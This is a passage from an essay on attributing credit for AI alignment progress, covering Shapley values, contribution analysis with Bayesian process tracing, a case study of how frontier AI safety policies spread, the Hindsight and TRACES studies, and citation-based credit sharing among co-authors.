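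But the team also needed electricity, and few people would want to credit the power company with progress in alignment. The Shapley formula doesn't determine whom to include, but a reasonable approach is to include those whose future choices the credit is supposed to influence. A prize committee might leave out a company that sold the team access to its models at the normal price, but include one that gave the team free access to an unreleased model.

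### An Italian test, and the cost of computing

The rule is easiest to apply when someone knows the value function. In Italy's national research assessment for 2011–2014, universities submitted up to two publications per researcher and assigned each to one author. A government agency scored the publications, and a university's funding depended on its total score. The agency also rated departments by the scores of the publications assigned to their members. If researchers in two departments had written an excellent paper together, only one department got the credit.

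*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed using Shapley values instead of the agency's rules, and tested the idea on data from Sapienza University of Rome. Here v(S) is the highest total score that the researchers in S could reach using at most two submitted publications each and counting no publication twice.

They give a small example with three researchers and a total score of 45, which the Shapley value divides into 14.5, 14.5 and 16. Averaging the scores of each researcher's submitted papers would give the first researcher 7.67 or 8.5, depending on which of two equally good selections the university submitted, while the Shapley values are the same for both selections.

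A department's credit is the sum of its members' shares, so redrawing the boundaries between departments doesn't change any member's share. The same approach would solve the merger problem in alignment if evaluators could agree to treat individuals as the players. Even then, an organization could raise its share by dividing one necessary job between two people.

Sapienza had 3,562 researchers and 5,909 publications in the exercise. That is far too many researchers for an exact calculation, because n players form 2^n sets. Lupia and colleagues first separated researchers whose publications did not affect one another's shares, which left one large group of 685. For that group they used sampling, in which a computer draws sets or orders at random, records what each player adds, and averages the results.

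To estimate one player's share to within ε units, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, the required number of samples is

ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

where r is the difference between the most and the least that the player could add. The number of players does not appear in the formula. With this method, the group of 685 took 11.75 hours, plus about 160 hours for some preliminary bounds, and the estimates were within 5% of the true values with 99% probability. An older sampling method would have taken roughly 3.33 years.

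Consider a result worth 12 units, shared among the 67 active technical organizations in alignment. If no organization ever adds less than 0 or more than 12 units, 569 random orders would put every estimated share within 1 unit of its true value with 95% probability. That takes about 38,000 values of v instead of 148 quintillion. But the average share would be only 0.18 units, which is smaller than the 1-unit error, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take a hundred times as many orders.

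Better methods keep appearing, and *ShapleyOG* (2026) matches the accuracy of its strongest competitor with up to about half as many evaluations of v. Its timing comparisons assume that one evaluation takes between 0.01 and 10 seconds. In alignment, an evaluation means working out how the field would have developed if only certain organizations had existed, and a faster algorithm can't do that. A panel of experts could perhaps judge the 32 sets that five organizations form. For now, Shapley values are more practical for a single result with a handful of contributors than for the whole field.

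### Dividing progress between computing power and algorithms

Researchers have also used Shapley values to explain why AI systems became more capable. Here the players are causes, such as computing power, data and better algorithms, and the value function is an equation fitted to past models. The equation can predict the performance of combinations that nobody built, such as an old design trained with modern computing power.

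Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing what is in a photograph. They imagined replacing an early model's algorithms, data and computing power, one at a time, with those of a later model. The credit for each depended on the order of replacement, so they averaged over all six orders. Between AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, and ResNet50, algorithms received 64.9% of the credit and computing power 35.1%. Between AlexNet and the larger ViT-H/14, the shares were 43.7% and 44.4%, with the rest going to data.

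For language models, the starting point matters at least as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes about 81% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and 19% to more efficient algorithms. If the comparison starts with a 2018 transformer, the algorithms' share falls to about 7%. That baseline already includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, so its inventors get no credit for it.

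*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) includes companies in the calculation, which covers 809 models. Computing power explained 32% of the variation in the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, or 45% among major developers alone. Lasting differences between companies explained 14% to 34%, depending on the models included. These are shares of the differences between models, not shares of progress. A separate calculation attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to computing power.

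A percentage can also hide how much the causes depend on one another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving in computing power, but the saving measured with the improvements together was only 7.9-fold. They also found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they aimed for better performance, which takes more computing power. Part of the gain therefore exists only because of the combination. With two players, the Shapley value splits such a gain equally, which is a convention that experiments can't show to be correct.

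### When the order really happened

The standard formula treats every order as equally plausible, although some organizations did their work years before others. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) argued in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* that this is unfair to pioneers. Their example has three problems and four algorithms. Algorithm 1 solves the first two problems, algorithm 2 solves only the first, algorithm 3 only the second, and algorithm 4 only the third.

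| Way of giving credit | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 | Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Time-ordered Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two years earlier, *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) had recommended the ordinary Shapley value because measuring contributions by removing one algorithm at a time penalizes groups of similar ones. The last row assumes that algorithms 2 and 3 came out in 2015, algorithm 1 in 2016 and algorithm 4 in 2017, so algorithm 1 solved nothing new. The time-ordered value averages only over orders that respect these dates, with algorithms from the same year in any order. Symmetry then applies only within a year, so an algorithm released in December can share credit that it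 would lose if it came out in January.

The difference can be large. Kotthoff and colleagues analysed competitions between programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. In one track, the 2014 program dimetheus ranked first by ordinary Shapley value but ninth by the version that accounts for dates, because strong earlier programs could already solve many of the same problems. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used both versions to track progress in the same kind of program.

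Ordering by date works well here because each program solves problems on its own, but it works badly for contributions that depend on each other. If A and B published their training methods in 2024 and C built the test in 2026, the time-ordered values for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 12. If C built the test first and A and B followed in the same later year, the values are 6, 6 and 0. Early theoretical work in alignment, which may be useless until somebody finds a way to apply it, would get no credit.

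Sempere considers it a strength of the ordinary Shapley value that it ignores dates. A government may build vaccination clinics before a charity offers to send reminders, or the charity may be ready first and have to wait for the clinics. The credit is split the same way in both cases, so nobody can gain by waiting to complete the project last. It seems sensible to consider dates when a later organization repeats what an earlier one could already do, but much less important when each needs the other.

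### Credit and funding decisions

Sempere goes further and argues that donors should use Shapley values to decide what to fund. When Alice and Bob went by counterfactual impact, they chose a joint project worth 15 units over two separate projects worth 10 each. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so going by Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects, which are worth more in total. Sempere gives an informal proof that if everyone maximizes Shapley value per dollar, total value will be as large as possible.

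Critics replied that if Bob has already paid for half of the joint project, Alice should complete it. But her share of it is still 7.5, so if she simply chose the project with the higher Shapley value, she would fund her separate project and get 10.

Accounting for what each person could still do fixes the calculation. Alice's money is now worth 10 alone, and Bob's is worth nothing without hers. She adds 10 if she comes first and 15 if she comes second, so her Shapley value in the joint project is 12.5, and she should join. The same method works for Parfit's second rescue mission, where four people are needed to save a hundred miners and you could save 50 others alone. You add 100 lives if you come last and 50 otherwise, an average of 62.5, more than the 50 you would save by leaving.

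The repair works because your share rises exactly when the total does, provided your choice changes only the value of what everyone achieves together. Such a choice affects your share only in the orders where you come last, which are 1/n of all orders. You could therefore make the same decision by comparing the totals, without using the Shapley value.

A commenter on Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* made a similar point. Maximizing the sum of everyone's Shapley values is the same as maximizing total value, but maximizing only your own can mislead you. On this view, people can use Shapley values to help judge a track record or reward past work, but not to decide what to fund. Manheim agreed that they were the wrong tool and edited the post, but objected that "just model counterfactuals better" does not explain how people should cooperate.

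The vaccine example shows how Shapley values could lead a funder to pay for too many attempts. Three teams each have a 50% chance of success, a vaccine is worth 6 units, and each attempt costs 1. The expected value of all three attempts is 5.25 units, so each team's Shapley value is 1.75. All three look worth funding because 1.75 is more than the cost of an attempt, but the third attempt adds only 0.75 units.

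*Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a research budget of $200,000 and five proposals, each able to use up to $100,000. The proposals produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of value per thousand dollars. Funding the best two in full produces 1,310 units. If the funder instead divides the money so that every proposal gets as close as possible to its Shapley value, even the weakest receives $28,900, and the total falls to about 947 units. Bei and colleagues consider this a fair compromise, partly because it gives similar treatment to the second and third proposals, which are almost equally good. But a funder who wants as much progress as possible would lose more than a quarter of what the budget could achieve.

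### Rewarding the worse route

Credit also affects what researchers choose to do. For instance, someone who needs a piece of software can build on another group's work or start from scratch. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that fair credit can reward the worse choice.

In their construction, a creator can reach a result by two routes. The worse route is worth a small amount δ, say 0.1, and depends only on the creator. The better route is worth 1, but its value comes entirely from somebody else's earlier contribution. Efficiency and the null player axiom give the creator 0.1 for the worse route and nothing for the better one, so a creator who wants credit will take the worse route, however small δ is.

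This case is extreme because the creator adds nothing on the better route, but a milder one has the same problem. Suppose a non-profit can combine its work with another group's open-source toolkit to produce a test worth 12 units, with both contributions necessary. It can instead write its own toolkit and produce a test worth 7. Its Shapley value is 6 if it uses the existing toolkit and 7 if it doesn't, so it gains one unit of credit by choosing the option that gives the field five fewer units of progress. Here the choice changes what the smaller sets can achieve as well as the total, so a higher share no longer means a higher total.

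By the theorem, no rule that satisfies efficiency and additivity can fix this by giving the non-profit extra credit for avoiding the worse route. The proof splits the value function into the value on the route taken and the value on the other route. The second part is worth nothing in the world that happened, so by efficiency the credit for it must add up to zero. Since the model does not allow negative credit, everyone gets zero for it. By additivity, the route not taken then has no effect on anyone's total credit.

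Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a weaker condition than additivity is enough for this result, and that giving credit in chronological order does not avoid it. Dropping the weaker condition does avoid the result. For example, a rule could divide the value equally among everyone who could have contributed on any route. The non-profit would then get 6 units for the better test and 3.5 for the worse one, so it would use the existing toolkit. But this rule gives the same credit to someone who wrote the toolkit and someone who fixed a small bug in it.

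The model also assumes that v never falls when another player joins, which excludes harmful contributions, such as those of an organization whose published research helps companies build dangerous models faster. The proof relies on this assumption too, because if credit could be negative, shares of +5 and −5 would also add up to zero. The Shapley formula works with harms, but it gives a single net figure, so an evaluator who wants to see benefits and harms separately has to calculate a value for each.

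## Contribution analysis: testing the causal story step by step

Calculating counterfactual impact or Shapley values requires putting a value on worlds that never existed. Evaluators of foreign aid and public policy have the same problem. If a programme advises a ministry and the ministry then changes its policy, evaluators can't observe what the ministry would have done without the advice, and an election, a budget crisis or another donor may also have influenced the change. Many of these evaluators no longer ask how much of the change the programme caused, and instead ask whether and how it contributed.

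Contribution analysis is the best-known way to answer this question. It starts from a theory of change, the stated chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to produce an outcome, and tests each step against evidence and rival explanations. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, introduced the idea in 1999. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) recounts that Mayne first meant it as a practical way to get more out of a programme's monitoring data. At that time, he still considered counterfactual designs such as randomized trials better for establishing causes. By 2011 he was arguing that such designs are often impractical, inappropriate or impossible for complex programmes.

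The purpose of evaluation was also changing. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) distinguishes accountability, which includes deciding whether to continue or expand a programme, from learning how and why it worked and whether it would work elsewhere. An experiment that measures a net effect may be enough for accountability. Contribution analysis is mainly for learning, so it is more useful to people who want to repeat a success than to a prize committee.

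### What counts as a contribution

Mayne came to think of a programme as one part of a "causal package", a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The programme contributed if the rest of the package would not have been enough on its own, even if another package could have produced the same result.

This gives a different answer for A, B and C, where A and B can each supply a training method and C supplies the only test. C's test and A's method are enough for the result, so A can be a contributing cause even though its counterfactual impact is zero. Suppose the companies trained their models with A's method and never used B's. An evaluator who traces what happened would conclude that A contributed and B did not. Counterfactual impact and Shapley values cannot distinguish A from B, because they depend only on what each set of organizations could have achieved.

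Mayne set four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed:

- It has a reasoned and plausible theory of change, which at least some of the key people accept.
- It carried out its planned activities.
- The chain of expected results occurred.
- The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged what they contributed.

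A programme can meet the first three conditions without having caused anything. For example, a non-profit that promotes a safety test can have a sensible plan, carry it out and see the result it wanted, even if the company was about to adopt the test anyway. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the fourth condition. Mayne later split it into two requirements, accounting for other influences and disproving alternative explanations.

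### Six steps, repeated as needed

To check these conditions, Mayne proposed six steps:

1. Set out the cause-and-effect question, including how much confidence the decision requires.
2. Develop a theory of change, with the assumptions and risks behind each link.
3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and other influences.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weakest links.
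5. Seek more evidence about those links.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

By 2025 evaluators were using the name "contribution analysis" for quite different practices, so the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group brought experienced practitioners together to agree on good practice. *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026) keeps the six steps but changes how evaluators should carry them out. According to the Group, they should first explain how the change came about, and only then work out the programme's part in it. This order seems wise because evaluators who start with the programme may miss causes unconnected to it.

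Evaluators should also keep revising the theory as evidence comes in and involve people with different views of the programme at every step. The Group admitted that its own evaluators had used the method too little or inconsistently.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

The six steps include gathering evidence but give no way to judge how strongly a given interview or document supports the causal story. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016) criticized existing theory-based methods for this gap in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*. They proposed process tracing, a method from political science in which the evaluator works out what traces each step of the story would have left if it had happened, then looks for them.

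Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, used process tracing to ask whether a World Bank report had influenced reforms in an unnamed middle-income country. They divided the story into small interactions, recording who did what and why somebody else would have responded. For example, they theorized that Bank officials had consulted national officials about drafts, and that the national officials championed the report's ideas because they had come to see them as partly their own.

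If the report had shaped the reforms, the two should have had at least some ideas in common, so finding no overlap would have counted heavily against the causal story. Finding overlap would have proved little, since a domestic think tank had reached similar conclusions. Distinctive wording from the report in the final reform document would have been much stronger evidence, if nobody else had proposed anything similar. Evaluators often call a search for evidence the story needs a "hoop test", and evidence that would strongly support it a "smoking gun".

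Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, expresses this in numbers. Suppose the claim is that a non-profit's advice led a company to adopt a safety policy, and the evaluator initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. An internal memo in which the policy's author proposes adapting the non-profit's draft would be a smoking gun. Most companies would never write such a memo, so the evaluator expects to find one only 30% of the time if the claim is true, but just 2% of the time if it is false. If the memo turns up, the probability of the claim becomes

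(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 94%

If a proper search finds no memo, the evaluator uses the chances of that result, which are 70% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false, and the probability of the claim falls to 42%. A record of meetings between the non-profit and the company is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, but quite likely to exist even if it is false, so its absence would count against the claim more than its presence would support it.

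| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo adapting the non-profit's draft | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Record of meetings | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

Finding the memo can nearly settle the matter, but not finding it means little. Evidence about the meetings is most informative if it shows that they never took place. The result also depends on the evaluator's initial confidence. An evaluator who started out 10% confident would be only 63% confident after finding the memo.

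These figures are judgements, and an evaluator who has already seen the evidence can easily choose ones that suit the preferred story. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* therefore recommends setting both probabilities before collecting any evidence. The sources must also be independent. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the record of meetings would raise belief from 50% to 78%, but if the second source only repeats the first, belief should stay at 66%.

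Evidence that an evaluator cannot get may still exist. Beach and Raimondo tried repeatedly to interview the national officials and failed. Likewise, if an AI company refuses an evaluator access to its files, the evaluator has not established that there is no memo, so belief should stay at 50% rather than fall to 42%.

Political scientists disagree about how much this adds. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) critically examined several of its supporters' claims, including that it allows causal inference when researchers revise their theories as they go. *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) replied with a much more positive view and tried to clear up confusion about when hypotheses must exclude one another. This matters for attribution because two organizations can both have contributed. The evaluator should compare "the non-profit contributed" with "the non-profit did not contribute", not with "the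 government contributed".

### Why AI developers wrote frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies. Possible causes of their spread include METR, a non-profit that evaluates companies' models; Anthropic, which published the first policy; and the governments behind the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The companies might also have written policies without any of them.

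**Step 1** is to ask whether each candidate contributed to the spread of written policies. Whether the policies made AI safer is a separate question that needs different evidence.

**Step 2: the theory of change.** METR set out its theory in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. A developer would commit to pausing if its models' dangerous capabilities exceeded what its protective measures could handle. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, developers would learn from following them, and regulators could eventually draw on that experience.

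The other candidates fit into this chain. Anthropic could have shown rivals that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, and governments could have made it embarrassing not to have one. All three may belong to the same causal package.

**Step 3: the existing evidence.** The link from METR to Anthropic is the best documented. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Suppose such an acknowledgement was 60% likely if METR had shaped the policy and 5% likely if it had not. The second figure is above zero because companies sometimes thank advisers out of courtesy. Someone who began with 50% confidence that METR had shaped the policy would then raise it to 92%.

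But METR may have shaped the policy's content without causing the decision to have one. Anthropic had announced in March 2023, six months earlier, that it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. METR's published explanation can't have prompted the policy either, because the explanation already cites an Anthropic blog post on responsible scaling, so any influence must have come through earlier contact. Anthropic also credited policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

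A policy by Magic, a smaller AI developer, also shows signs of METR's influence. METR had used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to new challenges. In METR's 2025 comparison of the dangers that each policy covers, only Magic's entry has that exact phrase. Magic probably didn't come up with it independently, but could have picked it up from somebody else who had read METR's work.

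The evidence for Anthropic's influence on other companies is weaker. The early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a similar structure, which could be because the other two copied Anthropic or because all three took ideas from METR. None of the other eleven companies called its document a responsible scaling policy, but a competitor might well borrow an idea and avoid its rival's name for it.

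The evidence for governments' contribution is mostly about timing. In September 2023, the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including responsible capability scaling. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had replied by 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

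METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies. METR (2025) compared twelve in March 2025, just after the deadline, and still counted twelve in December. Seven of the nine additional companies were among the original sixteen signatories. This is the pattern a deadline would produce, but some of the nine policies may be older than METR's first comparison, so an evaluator would need to check each date.

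**Step 4: the story and its challenges.** The rival explanation is strongest for the earliest policies. In October 2023, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reported that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. After the Seoul summit, its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted developers that had already published a framework from having to publish one.

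It is less convincing for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All three had answered the UK's questions in 2023, but METR's comparison ten months later covered three other companies. They had policies by March 2025, after promising in Seoul to publish them. Perhaps they signed because they already planned to publish, in which case the summit may have affected only the date. The summit's counterfactual impact would then be the value of having the policies earlier, as with a research method that a rival would have developed six months later.

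Signing was not enough either, since only ten of the sixteen companies had published a policy that METR counted by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among the signatories without one, and notes that IBM had only summarized its existing practices. This weakens the claim that any large developer would have written a policy anyway, because several didn't even after promising to.

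The candidate causes also partly overlap. METR wrote in 2023 that it had been consulting with several parties about responsible scaling, and it cited a speech by the UK's Technology Secretary in a footnote to that remark. If METR helped shape the government's request, treating the government as a rival cause would leave out part of METR's contribution.

**Step 5** is to gather the missing evidence. An evaluator should ask the companies for dated drafts of their policies. If Amazon had a nearly finished policy before May 2024, the Seoul commitments could have done little more than speed it up. If the first draft cites the commitments as the reason for writing it, the case for crediting the governments becomes much stronger. METR could say which companies it advised and when. METR's *Published company policies* offers developers help with writing policies and links to example drafts, so an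 evaluator could also search the later policies for wording from those examples.

**Step 6: the revised story.** METR very probably helped shape the first policy, though Anthropic had already planned something like it. The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish, or at least publish sooner. Anthropic's example may have made publishing easier for others, but the similarity of their documents is not good evidence of that.

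An evaluator also has to specify what spread. METR had wanted developers to commit to pausing development if their protections fell short. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In METR's 2025 comparison, the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI contain no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had signed. An evaluator who only counted documents would still record these four policies as successes.

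Later policies will be harder to interpret because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A new policy may show only that a company is obeying the law. METR hoped that voluntary policies would inform regulation, and its 2023 footnote also cites a press release by a California state senator. An evaluator could start there, but neither is yet evidence that METR influenced the law.

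### Shares, authors and harms

Other methods fail in this case because there was only one Seoul summit, its effects are mixed up with those of METR and Anthropic, and nobody can estimate v for every combination of the three. Contribution analysis still gives a useful answer and shows which documents would improve it.

Contribution analysis does not show how to divide the credit. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, discuss the British government's development finance institution, which tries to attract private investment to poorer countries alongside other organizations. If none of them could have attracted the money alone, each can claim all of it, but each can also be told that it achieved nothing by itself. Ton and colleagues call funders' question about the size of a contribution legitimate but unanswerable in such cases. A 94%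 probability that METR contributed does not help, because it measures confidence that there was a contribution, which could still be very small.

Ton and colleagues suggest two partial answers. An evaluator can rank contributors, for instance by concluding that one was the most important source of finance, and can sometimes estimate a range. In an evaluation of a business support programme in Ethiopia, researchers compared the profit growth of supported and unsupported firms. They put low and high estimates from this comparison into a model of the national economy to calculate how many jobs the programme had created, assuming gains only in sectors where case studies had found a clear contribution. But this method relied on comparing many firms, and the twenty or so signatories of the Seoul commitments are too few and too different for a similar comparison. Ton and colleagues accept that no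 such estimate is possible when the causes work only in combination.

The answer also depends on who writes the account. In its 2025 report, METR states that it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies. It had claimed less credit in 2023, when it credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked large numbers of people who had worked on similar ideas. The UK government could write an equally accurate account that begins with the Technology Secretary's request and barely mentions METR. Most of the counts in this case come from METR, which has an interest in the result.

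Defenders of the method reply that an evaluator can limit this bias by inviting sceptics and people with rival accounts to take part, and by publishing the evidence behind each link. Ton and colleagues advise against forcing everyone to agree on one model. But these safeguards are expensive. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Dart's *Assessing research contribution claims* proposes a minimum version for people who are not trained evaluators, the "what else test", in which they ask what else could have caused the change. This test would at least stop a non-profit from claiming credit for a policy just because it had once met the people who wrote it.

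Harms are easy to miss, because people usually write a theory of change to explain how a programme will succeed. If the chain runs from advice to policies to safer models, evaluators are unlikely to look for evidence that the policies made things worse. METR itself noted that this could happen if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones carried on. Some readers also worried that METR would appear to be offering company policies as a substitute for regulation, and METR edited its explanation to reject that view.

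Contribution analysis doesn't exclude harms. The evidence table that Nielsen and Lemire recommend has room for unintended negative effects, and one of the standard diagrams that Ton and colleagues use has a box for unanticipated results. But evaluators are much more likely to fill these in if they map the harmful pathways before collecting evidence.

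## Tracing credit through papers and citations

Much of the evidence about frontier safety policies came from acknowledgements, footnotes and borrowed phrases. Researchers leave this kind of evidence far more regularly, because their papers list their employers and funders and cite the earlier work they used. An evaluator can therefore follow credit from paper to paper without interviewing anyone.

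In the 1960s, two US government agencies paid for large studies that manually traced finished technologies back to the research behind them. The studies reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Department of Defense wanted to know how much its research spending had improved its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) covers twenty pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. For each one, a team of specialists looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used, then traced these advances back to "events". The teams identified 710 events, each consisting of a new idea and the work of testing it.

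Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. The department had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the knowledge used in the new systems. If every dollar had been equally useful to weapons designers, its share would have been about 60%. But the study started from weapons, and the other funders presumably had other products in mind, which nobody traced. Working backwards from one AI company's newest model would overstate that company's contribution in the same way.

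Universities, industry and the military's own laboratories each produced a share of the events within a few percentage points of their share of research funds. The event count therefore gave the department little reason to favor one kind of organization over another.

Hindsight's findings about basic research were controversial. Of the events, 61% aimed to meet a specific system requirement, and only a handful were basic research with no practical aim. A draft of the first report said that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds such research, expressed concern, and the department rewrote the passage to emphasize that recent science had contributed most when researchers directed it towards a need.

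The National Science Foundation (NSF) also commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which follows five innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). Specialists divided the events in each innovation's history into non-mission research (done for the sake of knowledge), mission-oriented research (aimed at a particular application) and development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and the NSF concluded that all five innovations had originated in it.

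The two studies disagree partly because Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Across the five innovations, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A short time window therefore excludes a much larger share of basic research than of applied research.

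The TRACES figures give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and a twenty-year window would keep 30% of those, or 21. If the other 30 events all followed the mission-oriented pattern, the window would keep 62% of them, or about 19. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%, and a ten-year window would reduce it to 48%. That is a large drop, but it still leaves much more basic research than the handful of events in Hindsight.

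The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of technologies and events. Hindsight examined upgrades and counted only what the previous generation lacked, so it excluded any science that both generations relied on. TRACES examined entirely new civilian inventions and stopped at their first introduction, so it left out the engineering that later improved them. Its teams also classified events without detailed shared rules, so they may have labeled too much research non-mission. Both studies counted events without weighting them. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, objected that Hindsight gave the invention of the transistor no more weight than any other event.

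Defenders of Hindsight reply that its events thinned out towards the early edge of the window, the opposite of what one would expect if the cut-off had hidden a great deal. This is a reasonable point, but engineers may have forgotten older sources, and each team had only about three months per system. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. It reported that directed basic research had taken about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected research had taken twenty years or more, about as long as the entire period Hindsight covered.

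The department had also hoped to calculate a financial return on research, but it failed to do so. Over 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so an evaluator would have to divide the cost of each event among several products. The advances also worked in combination, improving a system by more than the sum of their separate gains. The same problem of joint production makes v hard to divide in alignment.

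Anyone tracing alignment research has to choose a starting point too. Someone who compares a company's latest safety training with last year's version will mostly find contributions by the company's own engineers. Tracing how people came to train models on human preferences leads much further back, including to university work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

### Dividing the credit for one paper

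Many alignment papers have authors at several organizations. *Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) describes three common ways of dividing credit for a paper among its authors. Giving each author full credit favours people who work in large teams. Dividing credit equally gives too little to whoever led the work. The third way uses the order of the names, but the meaning of that order varies by field. Biologists typically give most of the credit to the first and last authors, while experimental particle physicists list everyone alphabetically.

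Evaluators can credit organizations by dividing each paper equally among its authors and adding up the shares by employer, which is called fractional counting. If a paper has three authors at a university, one at a company and one at a non-profit, the university gets 0.6 of a paper and the other two get 0.2 each. An author with two employers splits their share between the two. Under full counting, each organization would get credit for a whole paper, so the same paper would be counted three times. A prize committee wants fractional counts because they add up to the true number of papers.

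But fractional counting gives an organization more credit for listing more authors. If the university adds two students who made small contributions, its share rises from 60% to 71%, and the company's falls from 20% to 14%, even though the company's contribution is unchanged.

Shen and Barabási proposed to infer the shares from how other researchers cite the paper. If those who cite a joint paper also keep citing one author's other work, the research community probably sees the joint paper as part of that author's programme. The credit of author i is

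cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × sⱼ

Here j runs over the joint paper and every other paper cited alongside it. The strength sⱼ is the number of papers that cite both the joint paper and paper j. For the joint paper itself, this is its total number of citations. Aᵢⱼ is author i's equal share of paper j, or zero if i did not write it.

Suppose a university researcher and a company researcher write a paper together, and ten later papers cite it. Six of the ten also cite a paper that the university researcher wrote alone. Four also cite a paper that the company researcher wrote with somebody else. Then

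university researcher: 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 6 = 11

company researcher: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

The university researcher gets 11/18 (61%) of the credit, and the company researcher gets 39%. An evaluator can then add up these shares by employer.

Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them (81%), it gave the most credit to the laureates, wherever their names came in the author list. The third of nine authors on one prize-winning physics paper received nearly a quarter of the credit.

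The method erred on the 2011 physics prize, giving the most credit for both winning papers to a researcher who had co-authored each but led neither. The same error could easily occur in alignment, because it is a small field in which some senior people join many papers as mentors.

The method also can't correct for a community's unfairness in assigning credit. Antony Hewish won a share of the 1974 physics prize for the discovery of pulsars, and many scientists feel that Jocelyn Bell should have shared it. For the paper announcing the discovery, the method gives Hewish 25% of the credit and Bell 18.9%, the third-highest share among five authors. Shen and Barabási take this as a sign that the committee's choice matched other scientists' perceptions, but it isn't evidence that those perceptions were right.

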